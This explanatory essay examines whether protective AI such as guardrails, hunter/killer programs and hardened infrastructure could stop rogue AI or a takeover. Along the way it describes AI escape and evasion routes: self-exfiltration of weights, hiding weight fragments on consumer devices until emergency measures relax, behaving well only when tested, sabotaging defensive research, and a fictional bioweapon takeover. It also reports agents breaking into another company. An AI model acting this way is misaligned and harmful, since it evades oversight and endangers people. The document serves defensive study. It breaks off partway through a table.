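# Could protective AI systems defend humanity if AI took control?

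## What losing control to AI would mean and what a defence would have to do

Protective AI, also called "counter-AI", is any AI system that people build to defend themselves against other AI systems. Proposals range from programs that check another system's actions before it carries them out to programs that would search the internet for an escaped system and delete it. The question is whether these or any other defences could protect people if AI systems escaped human control or came to rule over them. No AI system has ever ruled people, so the evidence consists of plans, arguments, laboratory experiments, and real incidents on a far smaller scale than people fear.

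The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, gives a common definition of loss of control: nobody controls what at least one general-purpose AI system does, and getting it back under control would be "extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition, and neither does an agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal) that deletes the wrong files.

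Others use the phrase more loosely. According to the Hindustan Times, in *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), a United Nations panel of scientists uses a practical threshold, the point at which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the term in roughly this sense to a July 2026 incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company. The incident does not meet the strict definition, since OpenAI was publishing its own technical report on it by August. "Rogue" also has strict and loose uses. Strictly, a rogue AI acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intend, but *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) calls an agent rogue once it acts beyond the task it was asked to perform.

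In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. According to the report, a system capable of undermining human control would also need a propensity to do so and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Agents at the time lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the chance.

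That judgement goes out of date quickly. The February report estimated that the length of task agents can handle was doubling every seven months on average. By July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gave a range of four to seven months for certain software tasks. It projected that, if the trend held, agents would soon complete work that takes programmers days or weeks. The panel also concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

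### "Extremely costly" and "impossible"

The strict definition covers two cases that call for different preparations, and Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a scheme of defence on this difference in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need an emergency plan. If it would be impossible, an emergency plan would be useless, and only work done in advance can help. Control could be impossible to regain because of extinction or because of lock-in, a state of the world that those who suffer under it can no longer change.

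The line between the two can move, which is the more useful part of his argument. Suppose every autonomous robot stopped working unless human-controlled equipment renewed its authorisation, and the check was built into hardware that no software could override. Suppose too that every large power station had a physical off switch that no hacker could bypass. Humans might then be able to recall, at terrible expense, an AI system that would otherwise have been beyond recall, even though its abilities were the same. Gruetzemacher states the large assumption behind his examples, which is that systems that are secure today would also withstand a superintelligent attacker. If that assumption is wrong, it would be much harder to move cases out of his "impossible" category.

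During an emergency, nobody would know for certain which half of the definition applied. A government that misjudged its position would either give up while it still had a chance or risk wrecking its own power supply when it could no longer win.

### A sudden route and a slow one

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power over people, whether suddenly or by degrees.

The sudden version could begin with an agent that a company is testing in a data centre with an internet connection. Over one weekend, the agent copies its weights to rented computers abroad, breaks into telephone and electricity companies through previously unknown flaws, and locks out their engineers. By the time ministers meet, it can black out cities, and it does so whenever someone tries to remove it. Nothing like this has happened. Veiga reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned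 in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. This is one executive's conditional forecast, and taking over the internet would still fall some way short of ruling people.

In gradual disempowerment, the slow version, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any revolt by machines. For example, a country's banks, ministries and grid operators could hand one decision after another to AI systems over fifteen years. Every step would be legal and save money. The staff who could do the work by hand would retire, and no one would train replacements. If voters then wanted the grid's system switched off, the operator would explain that it could not keep the lights on without it. This could happen even if every system were aligned,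 meaning that it reliably pursued what the people it served intended. Gruetzemacher calls it "slow capture" when organisations and institutions lose control over years in this way.

Only some of these routes involve an enemy to fight. The *International AI Safety Report* covers active loss of control and sets aside the passive kind, where people come to rely on AI too heavily. Gruetzemacher includes both, calling them "adversarial" and "accidental" loss of control. Against an adversary, he wants deliberate measures of rising severity, each kept in force until someone has verified that the danger is over. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast.

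The circuit breaker suits accidents where many AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow and where disconnecting them ends the trouble. It would be much less useful against slow capture, because a trading halt relies on the traders still being there when the market reopens, and in the imagined country nobody is left who could run the grid during the pause.

### Before, during and after

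A defence can act before people lose control, while they are losing it, or afterwards. Beforehand, it has to remove only one of the conditions for disaster. Developers can try to train systems that have no tendency to undermine control, or operators can deny an agent internet access, money and permission to run code on critical machines. While people are losing control, the defence has to stop the system before it spreads. Afterwards, it would have to work against a system that already controls some of what people need to live.

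Switching off a data centre is the simplest tool available. During a test, it ends the experiment and does little harm. It may still work in the first stage of an escape, which Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when the system has begun to operate on its own but still depends on computers that people can identify and has no backup copies elsewhere. After that, switching off the data centre may only harm the people who rely on it.

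In his scenario, a rogue AI splits up its weights before anyone contains it and hides the pieces on many consumer devices. It leaves behind a small program that holds the credentials for those devices and monitors the news. When reports suggest that the emergency measures are being relaxed, the program reassembles the model and starts it with a prompt written in advance. The restored system would run very slowly, and getting so many credentials would take long planning and great skill at hacking or persuasion. Nobody has observed anything like this. Still, the example shows why the timing of a shutdown matters more than its size. Once the pieces are hidden, a government could close every data centre on Earth and still miss the copy.

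Gruetzemacher sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A weak system with no foothold is a nuisance. A swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across clouds and household devices could be very hard to remove. The worst case is a highly capable system that is also deeply embedded. Time mostly increases how embedded a system is, so a late defence is harder even if the system has become no more capable.

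During gradual disempowerment, the moments are hard to tell apart, and people living through it might never be able to name the day they lost control.

### What an AI system at large depends on

Even a highly capable AI system runs on machines that need electricity. Gruetzemacher counts five "survival dependencies" and argues that an advanced system would need all of them to operate globally, though some might be enough to keep it running in one region. His list omits human labour, which belongs on it for now. The United Nations panel still counts interaction with physical systems among AI's limitations, so people would have to do most of the repairs.

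| What the system needs | What it gets from it | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Compute: the chips and computing time on which it runs | Switch off clusters or whole cloud regions |
| Networks | Contact between copies, and access to other machines | Divide or disconnect networks |
| Robots | Physical action without human help | Disable them, or make them need regular authorisation |
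| Production | New chips, robots and spare parts | Stop or guard the factories |
| Power | Electricity for everything else | Keep physical off switches in human hands |
| Human labour | Repairs, transport and whatever robots cannot do | Refuse the work, and resist persuasion or bribery |

Every defence either takes one of these things away from the AI system or keeps it under human control. This is difficult because people depend on most of them too. Gruetzemacher ranks shutting down data centres among the least harmful options and shutting off power among the most harmful, because losing power could cut off medical care, food and water for billions.

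Data centres are also the easiest to find. According to recent estimates cited by the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has another 15%. These two governments could therefore reach most of the large machines if they agreed to. The estimates would not include the hidden copies on household devices.

### The jobs of a defence

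Gruetzemacher maps the response to a rogue AI onto the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's existing routine for handling computer break-ins. The work falls into five jobs.

A defence must first detect that control has been lost. This is difficult because current models regularly recognise when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and a system that behaves well only under observation will pass its inspections. The defence must then verify that an AI system really is acting outside human control, since a human hacker or an ordinary software fault could produce similar alarms, and establish how far the system has spread. Because a mistaken power shutdown would itself be a catastrophe, Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence before anyone orders one, but he acknowledges that reaching it may take time. His framework leaves out both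 detection and verification, which is a serious gap because responders need to know what to act against.

Containment stops the AI system from spreading or acting, without necessarily destroying it. Eradication removes every working copy. If people restore the networks while copies survive, the AI could spread again. One sure way to prevent this would be to keep the networks down permanently or replace all the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

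Recovery has to repair the damage done by the AI system and by the defenders' efforts to stop it. Gruetzemacher argues that recovery would also be inadequate if it got the machines running again but left power in a few hands.

This routine suits an escaped system much better than gradual disempowerment. Detecting gradual disempowerment means recognising a trend that many people profit from, and there may be no rogue copy to eradicate.

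### The main answers and who holds them

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, predicts that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any system that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block attacks much as a spam filter does. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse both men's reasoning in podcast interviews. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

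Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, has proposed hunter/killer AI, a program that would seek out copies of a rogue AI and delete them. Gruetzemacher relies chiefly on shutdowns prepared in advance and on sturdier infrastructure. The leaders of Finland and Norway want the law to require tests before release and ban systems that fail them, according to the Hindustan Times. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong, which leaves little hope for a rescue afterwards. In the same programme, LeCun calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment hold that even well-aligned machines would not be enough, and that the institutions around them would also have to change.

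## The case that protective AI can keep hostile AI in check

People who expect protective AI to work think dangerous AI systems will appear but will lose, because they expect most of the world's capable AI to be working for people who want to stop those systems. A rogue AI would then be roughly like a criminal in a well-policed city, who can do harm, perhaps terrible harm, but cannot take over the city.

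Protective AI can keep hostile AI in check only if the defenders' AI is about as capable as the attacker's and does what the defenders ask. Optimists have decent arguments that defenders can keep up in capability, but they have far more trouble making the AI trustworthy.

### LeCun's good AI and bad AI

In January 2024, LeCun told TIME that society should stay ahead of malicious users by developing AI quickly and openly, and "then it's my good AI against your bad AI". The interviewer asked what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate others built that goal into an AI system. LeCun answered that smarter, good systems would take it down, as police and armies do.

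LeCun gives his reasoning most fully in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expects developers to build systems about as clever as a cat and improve them in stages, adding guardrails as they go, rather than discover superintelligence suddenly. Many groups will do this at once, and some will produce systems that are both capable and controllable. No group will get far ahead, because breakthroughs spread. He says other teams reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months, with little detailed information. Knowing that something can be done makes it worth working out how, and engineers take what they know to new employers. He concludes that malicious people will have no better technology than everyone else. He also trusts most people to use AI well, so most of the capable systems should end up on the defenders' side. His prediction that AI assistants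 will filter out manipulation like spam rests on the same reasoning.

Fridman raised the example of nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who built them first. LeCun replied that AI would have no such moment, only continuous progress. Much depends on whether he is right, because if one developer's AI began to speed up its research, a rival that needed three months to copy each advance might fall further behind with every copy.

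TIME's interviewer objected to the comparison with the police, because the police have a monopoly on the use of force and nobody would have one in a world of freely available AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. This was a weak reply because the police win mostly for reasons other than better guns: there are many of them, the law lets them enter buildings, and a suspect cannot copy himself. LeCun's argument would be stronger if he added that protective AI needs legal authority and access to the machines under attack, as well as intelligence.

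LeCun's own account of the technology raises a second difficulty, because it implies that the good AI in his argument is still a research project. He told Fridman that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, are not controllable. He puts his hopes in "objective-driven" AI, which would choose its answers by optimising a stated objective that includes guardrails such as obeying people. He left Meta in late 2025 to work on related ideas at a startup, AMI Labs, which had raised $1.03 billion by summer 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

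LeCun can answer that language models are too limited to threaten humanity in the meantime, as he said in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). That would leave time to build controllable AI first. But in January 2024 he said that language models could not plan anything beyond what they had been trained on. That claim now looks wrong, because by July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

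LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed the recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run software they do not fully trust, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. This explanation fits his frequent comparison of AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable over decades by fixing one fault after another, without any general proof of safety. If he is right about the cause, engineers can fix the sandboxes. But the leaks happened at companies that would be expected to supply the protective AI, and a rogue agent, unlike a faulty jet engine, might copy itself to other systems.

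### Copying the attacker's strategy

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument from numbers more exact in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra mark never hurts, so the first player would always win too. Both players cannot win, so the second player can't have such a strategy. More generally, a player whose position is at least as good as the opponent's can use whatever works for the opponent.

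Suppose that a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and that people, with the help of aligned AI, control the other 99%. If people split their resources equally among 99 groups, each group has as much as the hostile AI. If the hostile AI finds a good way of gaining influence, such as buying up chip factories, each group can do the same. By symmetry, all hundred parties should end up with equal shares, so people as a whole keep 99%. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, had made a similar argument for games in which the total amount of influence is fixed.

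Christiano identified the premise that the argument needs, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run, whereas a hostile AI might know exactly what it wants.

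The conclusion concerns only shares of influence. It leaves the hostile AI in place with 1% of the world's resources, which could still be enough to kill a great many people. "Analogous" also has to cover cases where the defenders would not want to copy the hostile AI's strategy. If its best strategy is to release a virus, they would not want to release one of their own, so they need some other way to end up no worse off.

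Small differences in growth rate also compound. If the ratio of hostile to human-controlled resources starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 20% a year, it will be 1.2^*t* to 99 after *t* years. The two sides are equal when *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.2, or about 25 years. If the ratio grows tenfold each year, they are equal in about two years.

| Hostile side's yearly gain on the rest | Parity from 1 to 99 | Parity from 1 to 999 |
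|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 25 years | about 38 years |
| Tenfold | about 2 years | about 3 years |

In the right-hand column, the hostile AI's starting share is ten times smaller, which gives people nearly thirteen more years in the slow case but only one more in the fast case. Defenders with 25 years could notice the trend and cut the hostile side off from chips or money, but defenders with two years would have little time to agree that there was a trend. A large majority of the world's AI therefore gives people real protection only if the hostile minority does not grow much faster.

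Christiano himself named many ways in which the assumption could fail. The main ones include:

- People may not learn how to align AI, or aligned systems may be slower and more expensive than unaligned ones. Even if people succeed once, AI systems will help to build their successors, and the aims could drift from one generation to the next.
- Human bodies are fragile. An AI system that needs no air or food could damage the environment, and people would have to spend resources on staying alive that their opponent could spend on growing.
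- Human minds are fragile too. Contact with a very persuasive system might change what people want, so that their influence no longer serves them.
- Bargaining can favour the side that minds destruction less. A hostile system might make threats or take gambles that people would refuse.
- Some people will not try to align their AI. In the discussion under his post, Christiano worried that they might give their resources to an unaligned system "that seemed like a good idea at the time".

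Several of these would raise the hostile side's growth rate in the arithmetic. A plague would count as a sudden loss for people, and a persuaded population would count as a transfer from one side to the other.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised a deeper objection in the same discussion. Christiano wants aligned AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it and stay in control of it. Such a system respects its user's preferences, and users make mistakes. If the winning strategy is too subtle for the user to understand, the system may be unable to adopt it, while the hostile AI has no such constraint. The human side would then fail to copy the strategy even with equally good technology.

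Christiano replied that the system would serve its user's wish to gain flexible influence and keep control of it, rather than merely follow orders such as "start a car company". He said it could pursue that wish knowing as much about resources as an unaligned AI would, because it would learn from a still smarter AI. Dai objected that Christiano gave the user's preferences a narrow meaning when arguing that the system was safe, and a much broader one when arguing that it could compete. Christiano granted that his terms were confusing but did not think they hid an important problem.

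The argument about words does not resolve Dai's worry. A protective AI that asks permission for each step is easy to supervise but slow. If it is instead told to "keep us in the game" and works out the rest itself, it can match a hostile AI, but its users must trust judgements they cannot check.

### A guardrail without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, starts from the problem of whether a protective AI could be trusted. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he wrote that it seems logical to counter a smarter-than-human enemy with smarter-than-human help. But nobody knows how to build AI systems that are guaranteed to be safe, and the helper could itself go rogue if its operator abused it or lost control of it. Even slight misalignment might lead a system to seek power or its own survival, since both are useful for almost any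 other goal.

Bengio later proposed building a protector that has no goals. He and several colleagues described it, under the name Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It is non-agentic, meaning that it explains and predicts but does not act in the world. One part generates theories that could account for the available observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

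Developers train an ordinary chatbot to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people like. The Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. If a seller advertises a pill as a cure for baldness, the system would estimate the probability that the pill works and, separately, the probability that a seller would make that claim if the pill didn't work. Its designers hope that this would make the system honest, because its training would not reward pleasing or deceiving anyone.

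The Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail on another AI system. When that system proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

Imagine that an agent at an electricity company wants to install a software update. The Scientist AI has two theories that fit what it knows. It gives a probability of 90% to the theory that the update is sound, in which case the chance of serious harm is zero. It gives 10% to the theory that the update contains a hidden flaw, in which case the chance of serious harm is 50%. The overall estimate is

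0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

If the company has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the update. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have estimated the risk at zero and let the update through. The estimate would fall to 1% only if the guardrail assigned a 98% probability to the update being sound.

Bengio has long favored weighing every plausible theory instead of relying on the best one. In his 2023 essay, he compared dictators to machine-learning systems that consider only one interpretation of reality, and democracies to systems that weigh all interpretations.

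The example also shows how such a guardrail could fail. If its theories had left out the hidden flaw, the 10% figure would have been zero, and a clever attacker would look for flaws that the theories leave out. The guardrail could also fail if its limit were too high. If an agent took a hundred actions, each with an independent 1% chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one caused serious harm would be about 63%. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need a far lower limit per action. But a lower limit would also block more harmless work, so companies under pressure to get things done would be tempted to raise it.

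Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. It began with about $30 million from donors. AMI Labs, LeCun's startup, raised more than thirty times as much. At the launch, Bengio described a two-stage plan. LawZero would first show that the method works, starting from openly available models, and would then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading commercial systems. The second stage is essential for protection because Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The 2025 paper presents a design and arguments, but reports no test of a finished Scientist AI against a capable agent trying to get past it.

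### What a guardrail cannot reach

A guardrail stops only the systems that people attach it to. An AI system that had escaped to rented computers would not submit its plans to a guardrail for approval, and a criminal who downloaded an open model could run it without one.

Bengio treats guardrails as one layer of defense among several. Regulation can oblige companies to use safeguards, but he argued in a 2023 essay that it would leave many gaps. Some countries will have weak rules, companies and armed forces may cut corners to beat a competitor, terrorists will ignore the law, and governments may regulate too late. He concluded that humanity "needs a Plan B" for the rogue AI that appears anyway. His plan is a set of defensive AI systems that do not depend on the attacker's cooperation.

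Bengio wants a network of laboratories to build protective AI systems. The labs would be independent non-profits in several democratic countries, funded mostly with public money, and their single mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. A multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards, and perhaps pool computing resources and part of the funding. It would also work with a global body, which Bengio would like to link to the United Nations, so that non-democratic and poorer countries had a say in common standards and received safety methods worth sharing. The labs would pass any incidental discoveries useful for medicine or the climate to universities or industry.

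Bengio insists on several labs because any one of them might fail. A democracy could fall to an authoritarian government, or a lab could create a rogue AI by accident. If the labs have shared their progress, the rogue AI would face several good systems at least as capable as itself. Bengio's plan relies on the same symmetry as Christiano's argument, but Bengio would arrange the balance in advance instead of assuming it.

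The labs would be neither companies nor government agencies. Investors expect growing revenue, and Bengio notes that an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, so a company would be drawn towards agents. A government could turn the technology on rival countries or on its own opponents. The labs could not be fully independent, however. They would have to work closely with national security services to deploy their defences, and the people who fund a lab and operate its products will have some power over it whatever its charter says.

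The most contentious part of the plan is secrecy. Bengio wants the labs to keep many of their defensive methods confidential, because a rogue AI could read about any methods published online and design attacks to get around them. The labs would also withhold any advances in AI capability, so rogue systems would probably be based on the latest published research while the defenders were a step ahead of it.

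LeCun's defence relies on breakthroughs spreading to everyone within months, while Bengio's relies on keeping some of them secret. If the industry keeps secrets as badly as LeCun says, the labs would soon lose their lead, and a network across many countries gives spies and thieves more targets. But publishing breakthroughs would help attackers too if they learn from publications, as Bengio says. Bengio's network would also have to match the most advanced private companies before it could surpass a rogue AI that came from one of them. LawZero, a single organisation that donors paid to launch, is far from matching them.

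### Buterin's armour

Defenders could also rely less on matching each attacker by making targets harder to hit. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted this approach as defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he applied the idea to a well-known AI takeover scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In its darker ending, American and Chinese companies race to build superintelligence, and their misaligned systems cooperate through a joint AI called Consensus-1. In 2030 it infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

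Buterin's main complaint is that hostile AI advances in the scenario while ordinary people's defences stay roughly where they are now, even though there are cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI in the world can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and modest strengthening of the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others by the usual estimates, and an outbreak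 shrinks only when that number falls below one. An eighteenfold cut would be barely enough at the top of that range, and a tenfold cut would not be enough even at the bottom. An engineered disease could spread faster still. Sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment might matter more, because the attack in the scenario depends on nobody noticing it.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security specialists. An AI that finds software bugs is dangerous while only attackers have it, but once everyone has it, developers can use it to remove flaws from their own code before release. He therefore thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage, at least for the small amount of software on which people's lives depend. He cites a falling trend in bug rates that an AI research tool compiled for him, which is thin support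 for such a large claim. His stronger argument is that if millions of copies of a superintelligent AI could not write code without such flaws, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. A later section covers measurements of how AI attack and defence compare.

To counter persuasion by hostile AI, Buterin proposes a more fragmented media landscape and personal AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early example. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly less intelligent AI analyst. Getting such tools to everyone within a few years would be very hard, so he would accept starting with politicians, civil servants and key engineers.

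These measures could work without producing a clean victory, because, as Buterin points out, an AI in a powerful position might not attack at all if the attack had a high probability of failing even in part. He says his argument requires that physical security be run by local authorities not controlled by the leading AI, that the leading AI be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and that it not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

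Buterin's policy is less combative than LeCun's talk of police and armies. He wants more "armor the sheep" and less hunting of wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He favours spreading AI capabilities widely enough that no one actor gets far ahead, and he worries about a single dominant AI even if its makers consider it aligned. But he supports slowing down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware, because more time makes all of his defences easier to build.

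### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo answered point by point in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology, that hostility to open-source AI carries risks, and that building one dominant AI is a dangerous plan. He also suspected that a real takeover would be messier than the quick biological strike in his scenario.

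Kokotajlo's central objection is that the loyal analyst would not exist. In the scenario, humanity never learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. The leading company wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and its rivals have merged with it, gone out of business or built misaligned systems. The second-strongest AI could install the air filters but would not, and Kokotajlo expects the misaligned systems to cooperate with each other.

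Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, thought that being able to tell whether a system was misaligned might matter more than being able to build an aligned one. The misaligned systems would then have to keep people from discovering how to check. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but systems only somewhat above human level might find it difficult.

Kokotajlo also argued that defences like Buterin's could prevent a sudden and total defeat, but that winning the war that followed would take much more. France, for example, might secure its power grid against superintelligent hackers and still face an army of robots and drones from factories in the United States and China. He did not accept that protecting potential victims is always better than pursuing attackers. Societies deal with murder mainly by pursuing murderers, because dressing everyone in body armour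 is impractical.

Another participant in the discussion, the alignment researcher Abram Demski, pointed out that AI would also develop the defensive technology, and that misaligned systems could fail to invent the crucial parts or produce poor versions. Tom Davidson, a researcher who was more hopeful than Kokotajlo, suggested that a company could test for this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI against it. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would ever agree on what the omission meant. He said that outside experts could already list reforms that OpenAI ought to make to its own governance, but few people take the absence of those reforms as proof of bad intent. He allowed that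 things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built.

Some people have developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI in advance that could talk these people out of their delusions. One missing product does not prove much, but it illustrates a gap in the optimists' reasoning. They mostly show that defenders could have the right tools, and say less about who would pay for them before a disaster. Buterin accepts that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but replies that *AI 2027* does not describe today's world either.

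The two sides disagree most sharply about how large a lead a hostile AI would have. Kokotajlo thinks that defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had aligned its AI, but he expects the extra work of alignment to take more than three months. Davidson replied that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, which would make six months a small delay. He took this as a reason to keep several AI projects going, so that only one would need to succeed at alignment.

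Each of them could be right, depending on how fast AI capabilities grow. If capabilities grow by 20% a year, a system that is six months behind is about 9% weaker. If they grow tenfold a year, it is only about a third as capable. Davidson's argument is most convincing where the attacker must build things in the physical world before it can win, and least convincing where software alone is enough.

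## Sending AI after a rogue AI that has already spread

Bengio's guardrails and Buterin's air filters have to be in place before a rogue AI gets loose. If one had already copied itself onto computers in many countries, defenders would need a way to go after it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such a system were about to cause a catastrophe. His three options are shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, and fighting the rogue AI with other AI. The first two would hurt people as well as the AI.

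Vermeer sketches two kinds of narrow tool, digital vermin and hunter/killer AI, that would have little or no freedom to act on their own. He calls both speculative. AI companies are working on more modest measures, such as the monitors and emergency stops described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These would be little use against an agent that had already moved to other people's computers.

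### Digital vermin

Digital vermin would be self-copying programs that spread to the same computers as the rogue AI and used up processing time, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would not look for the rogue AI itself. Vermeer credits the concept to Edward Geist, a colleague at RAND, who imagined digital organisms escaping from simulations and going feral. Criminals already do something similar when they infect computers to mine cryptocurrency, but the vermin would do useless calculations instead.

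The vermin would have to be good enough at hacking to get into new machines and stay there. They would also have to rewrite themselves to survive in unfamiliar systems while the rogue AI tried to remove them. Vermeer would ideally add a kill switch so that people could get rid of the vermin afterwards, but he treats it as optional. The rogue AI might find the switch and use it, and cleaning up might not be the priority in an emergency this bad.

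Vermeer takes the hacking ability for granted, because a rogue AI that had spread around the world would presumably have it already. But if the rogue AI came from the most advanced laboratory, the defenders might have only older models that were worse at hacking. They would also reach the machines after the rogue AI did, and Vermeer notes that his argument assumes it has not secured the machines it controls against vermin.

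Even successful vermin would only slow the rogue AI, and they would also slow everything else on the same machine. A hospital couldn't use a server that hosted both. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* compares the idea to the cane toads that Australia introduced in the 1930s to eat beetles, which did little to control the beetles and killed animals of many other species.

### Hunter/killer AI

A hunter/killer AI would need the same hacking ability as the vermin to find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It would also need enough skill to beat an opponent that adapts and has plenty of computing power. Vermeer says it would also have to remain under human control or be effectively aligned.

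He suspects that nobody could build a hunter that was both skilled enough to win and safely under control. Suppose the hunter finds a copy on a computer that runs a city's water pumps. If a person has to approve every deletion on such machines, the copy may move while an engineer checks that the pumps will keep working. If the hunter can act without approval, it may keep up, but it may also delete the pump software before anyone can stop it. Wei Dai raised much the same objection to Christiano's corrigible AI. A hunter with enough freedom to win might also go rogue.

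Vermeer considers pairing the hunter with a guardrail AI, but the guardrail might restrict the hunter so much that it lost to the rogue AI. Defenders could instead limit what the hunter may delete without permission, for example to files that match the rogue AI's weights. That would be fast and fairly safe, but it would fail as soon as the rogue AI encrypted or altered its weights. Someone would then have to decide how close a match must be to justify deletion.

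Lawful access to whole data centres would give the defenders one large advantage. The rogue AI would probably have to steal computing time from scattered devices, fighting their defences as it went. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if capability depends on the amount of compute. More compute would help a hunter find software flaws and search many machines at once, but it would not get the hunter into a computer that was switched off. The defenders would lose the advantage if governments shut the data centres down to deny the rogue AI compute, or if the rogue AI was already running inside them.

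Vermeer concludes that AI tools look more likely to work than his other options and would do less damage to infrastructure, but that they remain "highly speculative" and bring risks of their own. He would use them as one layer of a defence, perhaps sending the hunter AI first, since it needs the network to travel, and then restricting the internet to contain whatever was left. He told Vox, "We have only bad options left to us." Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, broadly agreed with the paper's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

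### How fast a hunter would have to work

A small model with invented numbers gives an idea of what winning would take. Suppose that every copy of the rogue AI makes one more copy each day, so that the number doubles, and that the hunter then deletes a fraction *q* of all the copies. If there are *N* copies today, tomorrow there will be

2 × (1 − *q*) × *N*.

The number shrinks only if 2 × (1 − *q*) is less than 1, so *q* must be more than one half.

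| Share of copies deleted each day | Daily change in the number | Copies after 14 days, starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | grows by 20% | about 128,000 |
| 50% | none | 10,000 |
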